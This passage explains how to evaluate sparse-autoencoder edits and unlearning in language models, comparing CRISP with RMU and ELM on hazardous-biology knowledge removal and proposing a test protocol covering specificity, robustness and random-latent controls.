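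In *CRISP*, Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025) did test nearby knowledge, and they made the change permanent. They selected latents that fire more often and more strongly on virology papers than on general biology papers. They then fine-tuned the model to suppress those latents on the virology papers while preserving its activations on the general ones. The table compares CRISP with RMU and ELM, another fine-tuning method, on Llama-3.1-8B.

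| | Original | ELM | RMU | CRISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology questions | 68.3% | 41.4% | 34.5% | 30.9% |
| School and college biology | 76.8% | 62.2% | 67.8% | 74.1% |
| MMLU | 61.2% | 55.3% | 59.5% | 60.3% |
| Fluency on biology topics (out of 2) | 1.24 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.77 |

CRISP removed the most hazardous knowledge and lowered the score on harmless biology the least, by about 3 points, and by less than a point in Gemma-2-2B. However, Llama's fluency score fell by more than a third, so it became noticeably worse at writing about biology. School biology is also fairly distant from expert virology. A harder test would ask questions such as how the immune system responds to a virus, which Ashuach and colleagues give as an example of knowledge worth keeping.

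### A test for a clean edit

A good test protocol needs to cover all three kinds of specificity as well as the intended change.

| What to test | What a clean edit would do | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| The target behaviour in new wording | Change it as intended | Effectiveness |
| Facts on the same topic | Leave them unchanged | Control specificity |
| Other values | Leave them unchanged | Control specificity |
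| Unrelated facts and fluency | Leave them unchanged | General specificity |
| The same facts and values under jailbreaks or misleading context | Leave them as they were under those conditions | Robustness specificity |
| Random latents moved by an equal amount | Neither produce the target behaviour nor do as little damage | Whether the chosen latent matters |

The new wording should come from someone who did not write the examples used to find the latent. It should also avoid telltale words such as "morally", since a latent that detects only the word would otherwise pass.

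The same-topic facts used to test a value edit should be as close to the value as possible. After an edit to harmfulness, for example, the questions should cover how a poison acts, how to store it and how to treat exposure. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) shows why this matters. Under its stricter evaluation, every unlearning method tested forgot both too little and too much, failures that an earlier dataset had hidden. An editor may also fail to guess which topics will suffer. *Reviving Your MNEME* (2025) describes a way to predict them by using a shared sparse dictionary to compare the model before and after the change.

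To catch losses that an average score would hide, the editor should test the model on questions it reliably answered correctly before the edit, whatever the order of the options, and count how many it now gets wrong. If it gets none of 300 wrong, the true rate of loss is probably below 1 percent. Reporting no significant change in accuracy is much weaker evidence, since in Goyal and Daumé's study even an 8-point drop in MMLU for Llama-3.1-8B was not significant.

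Edits to the random latents have to change the activations by the same amount as the edit to the chosen latent. Using the same clamped value doesn't ensure this, because clamping latent i at t changes the activations by (t − fᵢ)dᵢ, whose size also depends on fᵢ and dᵢ. The edits should also be at the same tokens. Fifty random latents would give a reasonable estimate of the typical damage.

If the value latent damages facts on the same topic more than nearly all random latents do, the value and those facts are probably entangled. The random latents may also produce the target behaviour. Farrell and colleagues found this in one of their two models, where pushing along random directions whenever the biology latents fired removed hazardous answers just as well. In that model, the biology latents helped detect the topic, but the directions they wrote made little difference.
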